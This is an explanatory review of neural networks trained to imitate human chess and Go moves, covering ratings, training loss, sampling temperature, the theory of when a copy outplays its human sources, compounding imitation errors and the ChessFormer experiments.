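# Lessons from engines trained to predict human chess and Go moves

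## How engines learn to predict human moves

A human-move predictor is a neural network that takes a board position and outputs, for each legal move, the probability that a person would play it. Programmers train these networks on records of games between people, mostly chess and Go. Unlike an ordinary chess engine such as Stockfish, which looks for the move most likely to win, a predictor is trained to match the moves people play, whether or not those moves win. If half the players of a certain strength would play a move that loses a knight in a given position, a good predictor of those players gives that move a probability of about one half.

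Researchers call this kind of training imitation learning. The system learns to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, with no reward for doing well. Engineers also use it for robots and language models, where it is often hard to tell how good the demonstrators were or how well the system copies them. In chess and Go, researchers can measure both. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose chess largely for this reason. Websites record every move along with the position and the clock, people played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the players range from beginners to the world champion. Engines now play so much better than people that they can also grade human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it cuts the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, based on Stockfish's evaluation.

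Researchers can measure whether an engine trained to predict human moves plays better or worse than the people it imitates, and which of their errors it repeats.

### Ratings and ranks

A chess rating is a number from which the expected result between two players follows. In the Elo system, a player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by d points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Take a gap of 200 points. Then 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76% of the points. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, round this to a 75% win rate and remark that the best team in American professional basketball typically does worse. The widest gap they found on Lichess, the free chess site that supplies most of the data in this field, was 2,600 points, or thirteen such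 steps in a row. At that distance the formula gives the weaker player roughly one point in three million games, which nobody will ever check.

After each game the system adjusts both players' ratings, and a win over a much stronger opponent raises a rating more than a win over a weak one. Lichess uses Glicko-2, which builds on Elo and also tracks how uncertain each rating is. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote their paper, the mean Lichess rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Ratings are comparable only within the same pool of players, so a 1900 on Lichess may not match a 1900 elsewhere. Lichess also keeps separate ratings for fast and slow games.

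Go players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. They mostly describe strength by rank. Amateur ranks run from about 20 kyu, for weak players, down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 9 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. Ranks convert only roughly to Elo ratings. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) equates one amateur dan on KGS, a Go server, with about 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 79%.

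### From recorded games to a choice of move

A policy gives each possible move in a position a probability, and a policy network is a neural network that computes those probabilities. Programmers encode the board as a stack of grids, with one marking the stones or pieces of the player to move, another marking the opponent's, and so on. The network passes the grids through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer turns the results into probabilities that add up to one.

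Training compares the network's output for a position from a recorded game with the move the person made. The error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which for a single position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move played. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The result of the game does not affect the loss. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over millions of positions.

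The network's average loss is lowest when the probabilities it gives to moves match how often people play them. For example, suppose many people have faced a position with three plausible moves, and 60% played A, 30% played B and 10% played C. A network that outputs exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.90. A network that puts 98% on A and 1% on each of the others averages 1.85, because its loss is so high whenever someone plays B or C. In real data nearly every position after the opening occurs only once, so the network has to pool evidence across similar positions, but its target is still the true frequencies. If the training games mix players of different strengths without labels, the target becomes the frequencies for the whole group, which may not resemble those of any one player.

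Something still has to turn probabilities into a move. Programs usually draw one at random, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T: raise each probability to the power 1/T, then rescale so that they sum to one. For the three-move position this gives, in rounded figures:

| Temperature | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 (faithful sampling) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
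| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Near 0 (top-choice play) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Faithful sampling draws moves with exactly the predicted probabilities, while top-choice play always takes the most probable one. Suppose the network predicts move A with 60% probability, B with 30%, and C, which loses a piece, with 10%. Suppose also that A leaves the player with a 55% chance of winning, B with 50%, and C with 20%. Faithful sampling then averages a 50% chance of winning, just like the people in the data, and loses the piece one time in ten. Top-choice play always picks A, so it has a 55% chance and never loses the piece. Both methods use the same trained network and differ only in the setting that controls how a move is chosen from its predictions.

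Top-choice play can also err more often than sampling. Suppose the popular move A drops the piece and C is the good move. Faithful sampling then errs 60% of the time, and top-choice play errs every time. A claim about how strongly a predictor plays is therefore hard to interpret without its temperature, which varies across published work. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, ran their predictor, Allie, in both modes. One version sampled at temperature 1 with the rating set to the opponent's level, and another always played the top choice with the rating set to 2500.

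### Value and search

Many policy networks have a second output, the value, which estimates who will win from the current position. Training typically minimizes the squared difference between this estimate and the actual result of the game. Silver and colleagues define a position's value under a given policy as the expected result if both sides choose their moves by that policy. A value output trained on amateur games therefore estimates how amateurs would fare from a position. It may give a low value to a position that is winning only for someone who can find six precise moves, and that value would be correct for amateurs.

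Learning to value Go positions from human games is difficult because successive positions differ by one stone and share a single result, so a network can memorise games instead of learning to judge positions. When Silver and colleagues trained a network this way, its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games not used in training. They avoided this problem by training on 30 million positions, each from a different game that their program had played against itself.

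Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. The relevant version here is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of future positions one branch at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and goes down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is Q, the average value of the positions reached through that move so far. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. When the program reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, it evaluates the position with the value network and updates the averages along the path. (The match version of AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues' program, blended the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated playout to the end of the game.) After thousands of simulations,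 the program plays the move it visited most.

In the three-move position, such a search would examine A first because the policy gives it the highest probability. If the replies to A led to bad positions for the engine, A's average value would fall and the search would shift its visits to B and perhaps C. Search can therefore select a move to which the policy gave a lower probability, which makes the engine stronger but means that it no longer simply copies human play.

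### Go predictors as a route to strength

The early deep networks for predicting human moves came from Go, where researchers wanted to build stronger programs. Go programs in 2014 relied on tree search with random playouts and still lost to professionals. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and the programs wasted effort on hopeless ones. Experts see at a glance which few moves deserve thought. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) tried to train networks to do the same from records of expert games.

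Clark and Storkey's network had eight layers and received only the current board, encoded as each side's stones, sorted by how many empty points adjoined their group, and any point where the rule against immediate recapture forbade a move. They deliberately left out the previous moves because a network given the last move can predict well just by choosing a point near it. In actual play, that network would face opponents whose moves were much worse than the expert moves it had learned to rely on. The network's move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which its top choice matched the human move, was 41.1% for professional games and 44.4% for games by strong players on KGS. Clark and Storkey estimated its playing strength at around 4 to 5 kyu, far below the professionals in its training set. They had anticipated that a program could find the expert move half the time and still lose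 if its other moves were terrible.

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), published the same month, reported 55% accuracy for a twelve-layer network that also received recent moves as input. A co-author who is a 6-dan amateur tried the same task and scored 52%, give or take six points.

Maddison and colleagues' other contribution, skill conditioning, matters more for later work. It gives the network the player's level as an input, so that one model can imitate many levels. The KGS records held more games by low-dan players than by high-dan players, so a network trained on all of them without rank information would mostly imitate the weaker players, while training on the best players alone would discard most of the data. Maddison and colleagues kept all the games and added nine input grids, one for each dan rank, filling in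 the grid for the current player's rank. During play, the user fills in the grid for whichever rank they want the network to imitate.

Maddison and colleagues tested the network against a fixed opponent. It won 49% of its games when set to 1 dan, 60% at 5 dan and 68% at 9 dan. The win rate rose with the rank setting, but by much less than the difference in rank would suggest. By the Elo formula, going from 49% to 68% is worth about 135 points, while eight dan ranks at 230 points each would separate real players by more than 1,800. The network always played its top-choice move, which may explain part of the gap because it removes occasional slips at every level. The training data may explain more. Silver and colleagues trained on a KGS collection with identical totals, 160,000 games and 29.4 million positions, and they describe its players as 6 to 9 dan. If the two papers used the same collection,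 the network had few or no 1-dan examples to learn from.

AlphaGo's move predictor was a thirteen-layer network that took 48 grids as input, none of which encoded the players' rank. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, it matched 57.0% of the human moves in games not used in training. Silver and colleagues then improved a copy through reinforcement learning, in which it played earlier versions of itself and was adjusted to favor moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original worked better in the tree search. They thought this was probably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. Using the original network to propose moves, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

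Engines soon no longer needed human games to become strong. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, surpassed the best people at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by learning only from games against itself. Facebook AI (2019) trained its Go program, ELF OpenGo, on 20 million games against itself. The program's ability to predict professional moves levelled off before a tenth of the training was over, but its strength kept rising.

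### Prediction as a goal in itself

Demand for opponents and teachers at a human level revived interest in predicting human moves. Chess sites had long offered weakened engines, usually ones that looked fewer moves ahead, but players complained that these did not lose the way people do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by training AlphaZero's network design on games between people instead of self-play games. Maia does no search, because search made its predictions of human moves worse.

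Maia consists of nine separate networks, each trained to imitate players in one 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900. Tang and colleagues argued that because the networks are trained separately, their moves don't improve consistently with rating. For example, the 1300 network may play the right move, the 1400 network may blunder, and the 1500 network may play the right move again. In their tests, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 1% of positions for Maia, compared with 27% for their successor, Maia-2, which uses a single network for all levels.

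Maia-2 learns a list of numbers to represent each rating band, and its input includes two of these lists, one for the player to move and one for the opponent. Tang and colleagues preferred bands to raw ratings because play does not change in proportion to rating. Changing the mover's band altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's band altered it in up to 6%.

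Zhang and colleagues' Allie learns only two lists of numbers, "weak" for a rating of 500 and "strong" for 3000, and blends them. For a player rated k, the weak list's share is (3000 − k)/2500 and the strong list makes up the rest, so a rating of 1500 is 60% weak and 40% strong. Neighbouring ratings therefore get similar inputs even where data is sparse, though later layers can still respond unevenly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same blend for Maia-3 but moves the endpoints to 0 and 5000. Users can enter a rating of 5000, but no person has one, so the network's moves at that setting are extrapolated from human play and can't be checked against games by people at that level.

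Go got its modern predictor in July 2024, when KataGo, a leading open-source engine that otherwise learns from self-play, added a network called Human SL (for supervised learning). The user can set a rank or, for professional play, a year as far back as 1800. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the network can also predict how people play in handicap games. In *KataGo v1.15.x*, the forum thread that announced the network, the engine's developer described the project as "catching up" with what everyone did before AlphaZero. According to the thread's opening post, the predictions for one early corner invasion change abruptly between the 2017 and 2018 settings. Professionals were absorbing the new programs' ideas at that time, so recent records of human play already contain some imitation of machines.

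The predictors also differ in what they receive besides the player's level. A player's recent moves reveal their plans, although in principle choosing a chess move requires only the current position and a few facts such as castling rights. Tang and colleagues left the history out of Maia-2, which reduced the computation needed for training and let the model work on puzzles that have no history. Monroe and colleagues brought it back. Allie resembles a language model and started from the weights of one, GPT-2. It reads the game as a string of moves and never receives a board. It also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign.

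| Predictor | Input apart from level | Training games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg | Board and the previous 12 half-moves | 12 million per network, from Lichess, without the very fastest formats |
| Maia-2, Tang and colleagues | Current board only | 169 million rapid games from Lichess, 2013 to 2023 |
| Allie, Zhang and colleagues | All moves so far and the time control | 91 million blitz games from Lichess, 2022 |
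| Human SL, KataGo | Go position | A large collection covering many ranks and periods |
| Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues | The 64 squares, now and in the previous seven positions | Lichess blitz games, January 2023 to July 2025 |

The chess predictors learn from online games, most of them played quickly. In a blitz game, each side has only a few minutes for all its moves. The researchers discard moves made with under 30 seconds left because those are close to random, but the remaining moves are still quick decisions. The same people would make fewer mistakes, and perhaps different ones, with two hours on the clock.

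This work is relevant to AI safety because some proposals, known as imitation-based alignment, would try to make advanced AI safe by training it to act as a person would. Part of the appeal is that a copy should share people's limited abilities and familiar failings, so people could still supervise it, but this depends on the copy staying within human limits. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that calibrating a system's skill could help where imperfect people must oversee superhuman AI. In chess and Go, researchers can test whether a copy's ability stays within human limits, because players and copies both have ratings, but they cannot learn from these games whether a copy would inherit anyone's values.

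## The theory of when a copy outplays the players it copies

A network that has learned only how often people play each move might seem unable to play better than they do. Whether that is so depends mainly on the temperature. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the question a precise form and proved four short results about it. (They are not the group that built Allie, although a Zhang is the first author of both papers.)

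### Experts, reward and the average

Zhang and colleagues suppose that k experts produce the training data. An expert here is anyone whose moves are in the data, so a beginner counts as one. Write f_i(y|x) for the probability that expert i plays move y in position x. In each training position, chance picks one of the k experts, all equally likely, and that expert supplies the move. The moves in the data therefore follow the expert mixture:

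f̄(y|x) = [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

The reward r(x, y) measures how good move y is in position x. It could be 1 for the right move and 0 for any other, or the player's chance of winning after the move. A policy's score, R, is its average reward over a set of test positions. Transcendence occurs when the policy learned by imitation, f̂, scores higher than the best expert, so that R(f̂) > max R(f_i).

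The learner in this theory has unlimited data and can represent any policy at all, so training with the cross-entropy loss gives it a perfect copy of the mixture, f̂ = f̄. Proposition 1 then takes one line. The average reward of a mixture is the average of its members' rewards, so

R(f̂) = [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ max R(f_i)

Suppose three players find the best move in 40%, 50% and 90% of the test positions. A model that plays each move exactly as often as the three players do together finds it in 60%, their average. It scores higher than two of them and lower than the third. Such a model can't achieve transcendence, because at best it ties with the strongest player, and only when all the players score the same.

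### Low temperature as a vote

As the temperature falls towards 0, a policy's score approaches that of top-choice play. By Proposition 2, which builds on this, top-choice play outscores the best expert if and only if the policy also does so at some temperature below 1 and at every lower temperature. This reduces the question of whether a low-temperature policy outscores the best expert to whether the most popular move is, on average, better than the one the best player would have chosen, but it doesn't establish that top-choice play is any good.

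(Zhang and colleagues apply the temperature to the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. At temperature 1 their formula turns a 60% move, with alternatives at 30% and 10%, into a 43% move. The proof uses only the limit near 0, where their formula and the usual one agree, so the result carries over.)

In the mixture, a move's probability is the share of experts who would play it, so always choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a vote among the experts. In *Transcendence*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Zhang and Malach (2024) imagine a man who has never played chess facing a 1400-rated opponent while an auditorium full of 1000-rated players shouts suggestions. Everyone in the audience sometimes blunders, but they seldom all blunder on the same move, so he avoids most of their mistakes by playing the loudest suggestion.

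Playing the most likely move predicted by a model of many players has been called a majority vote, though the right move needs only more votes than any other single move. For example, one player might choose the right move 45% of the time and one wrong move 55% of the time. A second player also chooses the right move 45% of the time but plays a different wrong move the other 55%. A model that copies both equally gives the right move a probability of 45% and each wrong move 27.5%. Its most likely move is therefore always right, although each player usually errs.

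Proposition 3 involves only one player, who picks a move at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best one. Suppose the position has 30 legal moves, one of them best, and ρ is 90%. The player finds the best move 13% of the time, 10% on purpose and 3% by luck, and plays each of the other 29 moves 3% of the time. A top-choice copy, which plays the player's most frequent move, therefore always plays the best one. So a copy of one person can outplay that person, provided the person's mistakes vary from one occasion to the next.

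In Proposition 4, the knowledge is spread over several people. Each of k experts plays perfectly in one class of positions and at random in all the others. With ten experts and 30 legal moves, the expert who understands the position contributes 10% to the best move, and the other nine spread their 90% evenly over all 30 moves. The best move therefore gets 13% and each of the others gets 3%, the same frequencies as with the single erratic player. A copy that always picks the most frequent move again plays perfectly. No expert is perfect outside one class, so the copy beats all of them whenever the test positions come from at least two classes.

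A copy that always plays the players' most common choice can't find a move that none of them would play. Zhang and colleagues similarly write of their own work that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. But this limit applies to single moves, and the copy can still outplay the players over a whole game. A player who finds the right move 60% of the time would play forty right moves in a row about once in 750 million attempts. If the other 40% is scattered over many wrong moves, the copy would play all forty right moves in every game.

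### Scattered and shared errors

Propositions 3 and 4 both assume that wrong moves are random, which is the best case for a vote. But people also make the same mistakes as one another. An error is scattered if players who miss the right move choose different wrong ones, and shared if most players choose the same wrong one.

Take ten test positions. In eight of them, 60% of players find the right move and the rest scatter over several wrong ones. In the other two, a tempting capture draws 70% of players into the same trap and only 30% find the right move. Faithful sampling gets 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 5.4 positions right on average. Top-choice play gets all eight of the scattered positions right and both traps wrong, for a score of 8. The advantage shrinks and then reverses as traps become more common:

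| Positions with scattered errors | Positions with a shared trap | Right moves, faithful sampling | Right moves, top-choice play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.9 | 3 |

The vote removes errors that differ from player to player, but it makes the copy certain to repeat the errors that players share. Even at a temperature of 0.5, the copy falls for a trap 84% of the time if 70% of players fall for it and the right move is the only alternative.

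The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the correct one of two options, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be correct. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. *Jury theorems* calls this simple version, which assumes independence and competence, problematic. The ten positions in the first row of the table illustrate one difficulty. The average player gets 54% of them right, so a large crowd should nearly always be right, but it fails in two of the ten. The players are not independent in the sense the theorem requires, because a deceptive position misleads many of them at once.

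*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, acknowledges that a majority vote will not necessarily help, because nonexperts often share misconceptions.

### When players reach different positions

Abreu and colleagues also drop the assumption that all experts face the same positions. In practice, people comment mostly on what they know, so a lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does. Experts who know a subject therefore carry more weight in the data on it, which can make the copy outperform every individual expert even without a low temperature. They call this skill selection.

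Their theorem covers two experts, a and b. Let r_a be the reward that a earns on average in a given position and g_a the probability that a, not b, supplied the data for it, and define r_b and g_b likewise. Transcendence then requires that, averaged over the test positions,

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

In words, each expert must tend to supply more of the data where that expert is better. Suppose one chess player finds the right move in 90% of endgames and 30% of openings, and another has the reverse record. On a test split evenly between the two phases, both players score 60%, and so does a copy that weights them equally. But if each player supplies 80% of the data in their stronger phase, the copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% in both phases at temperature 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The copy's score is the two experts' average plus half of the quantity above,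 so the copy outscores the better expert only if that quantity exceeds the gap between the experts' scores.

Proposition 1 therefore depends on equal weighting, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Chess games depart from equal weighting to some extent, because someone who plays a particular opening every week supplies more of its positions than someone who avoids it, and presumably handles them better. The theory doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

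A more awkward assumption for chess is that every expert has a policy for every position and that the test positions can all occur in training. Zhang and colleagues concede that this becomes unrealistic at around move 15, after which almost every position is new. The network can then only estimate the vote from similar positions. That estimate may be wrong, and the propositions, which assume unlimited training data, don't account for such errors. To address this, Zhang and colleagues offer a map of the internal representations of ChessFormer, the network they trained to test the theory, in which positions with similar winning chances tend to lie close together. The map is some evidence that the network pools similar positions, but not that the pooled vote matches the one real players would cast.

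### Errors that compound

All the scores so far are averages over a fixed set of positions. In a game, a copy's own moves help determine which positions come next, so it may reach positions that the people it copies would have avoided. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) uses a car in a video game to explain the problem. A program learns to steer from a person who keeps to the middle of the road. Sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the edge. The screen then shows a view that is rare in the training data, so another error is more likely, and the car often ends up off the road. Bagnell reports three or four failures per lap and says that more training data never fixed the problem.

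The bound concerns a task of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses differently from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it, the total costs J satisfy

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

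One factor of T comes from the number of chances to go wrong, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can spoil. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal derivation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the copy never recovers, that step and all the later ones are spoiled, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Weighting this count by its probability and summing over all t gives roughly εT²/2 for small ε, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the expected number of spoiled steps. Errors do grow this fast on some tasks, so nobody can improve on T² without further assumptions.

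A chess game has a single result, and a lost game costs one point whether the blunder came on move 5 or move 35. The second factor of T therefore drops out of the result, but the first is enough to do harm. If every move carries an independent probability p of a blunder that loses the game, the copy loses 1 − (1 − p)^40 of its 40-move games:

| Chance of a losing blunder per move | 40-move games lost | Average moves from the first blunder to the end | Upper bound on those moves, T²ε |
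|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 12.8 | 32 |
| 0.5% | 18% | 3.8 | 8 |

This model is crude, since it assumes that the opponent punishes every blunder and never blunders. But it shows why strong players should be harder to copy than weak ones. Suppose imperfect learning makes the network's blunder rate one percentage point higher than that of the player it imitates. A weak player who makes a losing blunder on 5% of moves loses 87% of these games, and the copy loses 92%. A strong player with a rate of 0.5% loses 18%, and the copy loses 45%.

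Choosing moves at low temperature works like a vote among the players being copied. It can remove many scattered blunders from weak players' games but few from strong players' games, which have fewer to begin with. Strong players' records also contain fewer positions that follow a serious mistake, so a copy trained on them has less to learn from about how to play after making one. Copies of weak players may therefore play better than the people they imitate, while copies of strong players should tend to play worse.

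How fast errors compound depends on whether the player can recover. Ross and colleagues prove a smaller bound, J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε, for a copy whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. Here u is the most that one wrong choice can add to J if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In chess, that addition is small for a wasted pawn move and large for a lost queen. Bagnell similarly suggests treating T as the length of time one mistake continues to matter.

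Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy. The expert marks the right choice in each situation the copy reaches, and the copy trains again with these examples added to its data. In the driving game, this cut failures to almost none per lap. The method doesn't work with a fixed archive of human games, because nobody can ask the players what they would have done in positions they never reached, but search offers another remedy.

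### When longer games do not make a copy worse

The original bound fits human players poorly in one respect. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* restates it for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, but people vary their choices. If players choose among three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a perfect copy sampled independently agrees with any one of them only 46% of the time. If ε is the rate of disagreement, it equals 0.54, and the bound for a 40-move game is 864 spoiled moves, far more than the game contains. Yet this copy plays exactly as well as the people it imitates. Low move-matching accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that errors will compound. Whether they do depends on how far the copy's probabilities are from the true ones and how much those differences weaken its play.

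Later work measures error in this way, by comparing the probabilities that the copy and the expert give to whole sequences of moves. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from a recent theorem about training with the logarithmic loss, the same cross-entropy loss used to train human-move predictors. If one of N candidate policies is exactly right, then after n recorded games the squared distance between the copy's games and the expert's is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, with probability 1 − δ. The length of the game does not appear in this bound. If results are scored between 0 and 1, as in chess, the copy's average score falls short of the expert's by no more than the distance, and the bound on that distance shrinks as more games are recorded.

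The guarantee fails when no candidate matches the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that ordinary training can then produce a model whose squared error is larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. One of their examples is a model that sees only the current state but copies an expert whose choices depend on everything that has happened. Maia-2, which leaves out the earlier moves, fits that description if people's moves depend on plans they have already begun. Another example is a weaker student copying a powerful teacher. A network that computes its answer in one pass may be such a student when it copies a grandmaster who calculates ten moves ahead, though neither paper discusses chess masters.

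Part of this growth occurs even without drift into unfamiliar positions. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a model has to use one shared parameter for a common situation and a rare one. Over a long sequence, the rare situation produces such large total losses that training fits it at the expense of the common one, even with infinite data. For a simple class of models, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that reduces the worst-case growth factor from the length of the sequence to its square root, or from 40 to about 6 for a 40-step sequence, ignoring constants. It also proves that no efficient method that stays within the model class can do better in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

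A copy of strong players can be expected to fall short of them if the network cannot represent how they choose their moves, or if it has too few of their games to learn from. But a large enough network with enough data could in principle match them at temperature 1, whatever the length of the game.

### What ratings leave open

These results don't tell us how strong a copy of actual players would be, because that depends on how often the players make the same mistakes. Suppose a second group of players also averages 5.4 right moves in ten positions, and so might well have the same rating as the first. In four positions 90% of them find the right move, and in each of the other six 70% fall into a shared trap. Faithful sampling scores 5.4 for this group, as it did for the group with eight scattered positions and two traps. Top-choice play scores only 4 for this group, compared with 8 for the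 first.

Whether the score of 8 amounts to transcendence depends on how the mistakes are spread among the players. If all the players in that group have the same habits, the best of them averages 5.4 and the copy outplays everyone. But if the 30% who avoid the traps are the same people each time, and they also find the right move everywhere else, they score 10 and the copy is worse than they are. To find out which case real players resemble, researchers have to look at who makes which mistake in which position.

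## Controlled training experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained ChessFormer only on weak players' games and then measured how well it played, which is one way to find out how much a vote among real players helps.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues drew three training sets from about a billion Lichess games played from January to October 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a separate network on each set. ChessFormer 1000, for example, learned only from players rated 1000 or below. Each network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It reads a game as text, in the form "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and learns to predict the next character. It never receives a board, the rules or the players' ratings, so it has to infer the position of the pieces from the moves. The text includes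 the result of the game, but the training gives no reward for winning.

Zhang and colleagues measured the ChessFormers' strength against Stockfish, which they set to three of its weakened levels and gave a tenth of a second per move. To rate these levels, they first had each play several hundred games on Lichess against three of the Maia bots. The resulting ratings were 1552 for level 1, 1842 for level 3 and 2142 for level 5, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points. The ChessFormers then played 100 games against each level. A network that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

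The temperatures ranged from 0.001, at which a model almost always plays its top choice, to 1.5. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere Zhang and colleagues put ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450. Even a rating of 1450 is 450 points above its cap, which gives an expected score of 93% against the best players in its training data. Both networks exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, which is consistent with Proposition 1. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature, and Zhang and Malach write that it ended up close to the players it had learned from.

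In each set of 100 games, a player rated 1450 should score about 36 points against level 1, 9 against level 3 and 2 against level 5, so most of the information comes from the games against the weakest opponent. For results like these, the 95% margin of error over all 300 games is about 60 rating points either way, and any error in Stockfish's own ratings adds to it. Those ratings depend on the weakened engine's results against bots, which may differ from how it would do against people. Errors of this size can't explain a gain of 450 rating points, but they could easily hide a gain of 50, so ChessFormer 1500 may have slightly exceeded its cap.

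*CHSM8* (2026) describes a later chess transformer, rated 1837, and provides a rough outside check. The later network played 200 games against the ChessFormer with the 1500 cap and won 163, drew 30 and lost 7, which corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points. If the two papers' rating scales are comparable, ChessFormer 1500 would be rated about 1475.

ChessFormer's temperature also works a little differently from the one in the theory, because the network writes its moves character by character and the temperature acts on each character. Suppose 40% of players would move the queen to a certain square and 15% would choose each of four knight moves. The queen move is the most common choice, but the knight moves add up to 60%. A network that always picks the most likely character therefore writes "N" first and ends up with a knight move that only 15% of players would choose. This would tend to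 make ChessFormer somewhat worse at picking the most common move than the theory assumes, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

### Where the improvement comes from

Zhang and colleagues next examined 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of its moves, about 38 per game, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each alternative. They repeated this at temperature 0.75.

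| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's top three | One of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. In one example, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and every move except one rook move loses heavily. As the temperature falls, the network's probability shifts onto that move. In a quiet position with several decent moves, the choice among them hardly matters.

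Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from relatively large gains in a few positions. The distribution they plot does have a long right tail, but they don't state how much of the total gain comes from the tail, so it's hard to tell how few positions account for the improvement.

The gains from individual moves also don't simply add up over a game. Thirty-eight moves at 2.15 points each would come to 82 points, more than twice ChessFormer 1000's expected score against this opponent. Stockfish's estimates don't account for the later mistakes of ChessFormer and its weakened opponent, which cancel much of what a good move gains.

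### Why ChessFormer 1500 stayed at its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated players relative to 2000-rated ones. If so, better players' mistakes would vary less, and a vote would correct fewer of them.

They tested this by measuring how much players' choices vary in the same position. Their measure, normalised entropy, is

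H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share of players who choose a given move, the sum runs over all the moves and n is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. With 30 legal moves and choices split 60%, 30% and 10%, it comes to 0.26. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, between about 2,700 and 3,200 per set. The average entropy fell as the rating cap rose, as they had predicted.

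This is weak evidence for the explanation. Because few positions recur after the opening, the sample consists mostly of openings, with some endgames, and leaves out most of the middlegame. Entropy also reflects differences in taste as well as errors. If half the players open with the king's pawn and half with the queen's pawn, entropy is high, but both moves are good, so voting doesn't improve play. With only three networks, anything else that changes with the cap would fit the pattern just as well.

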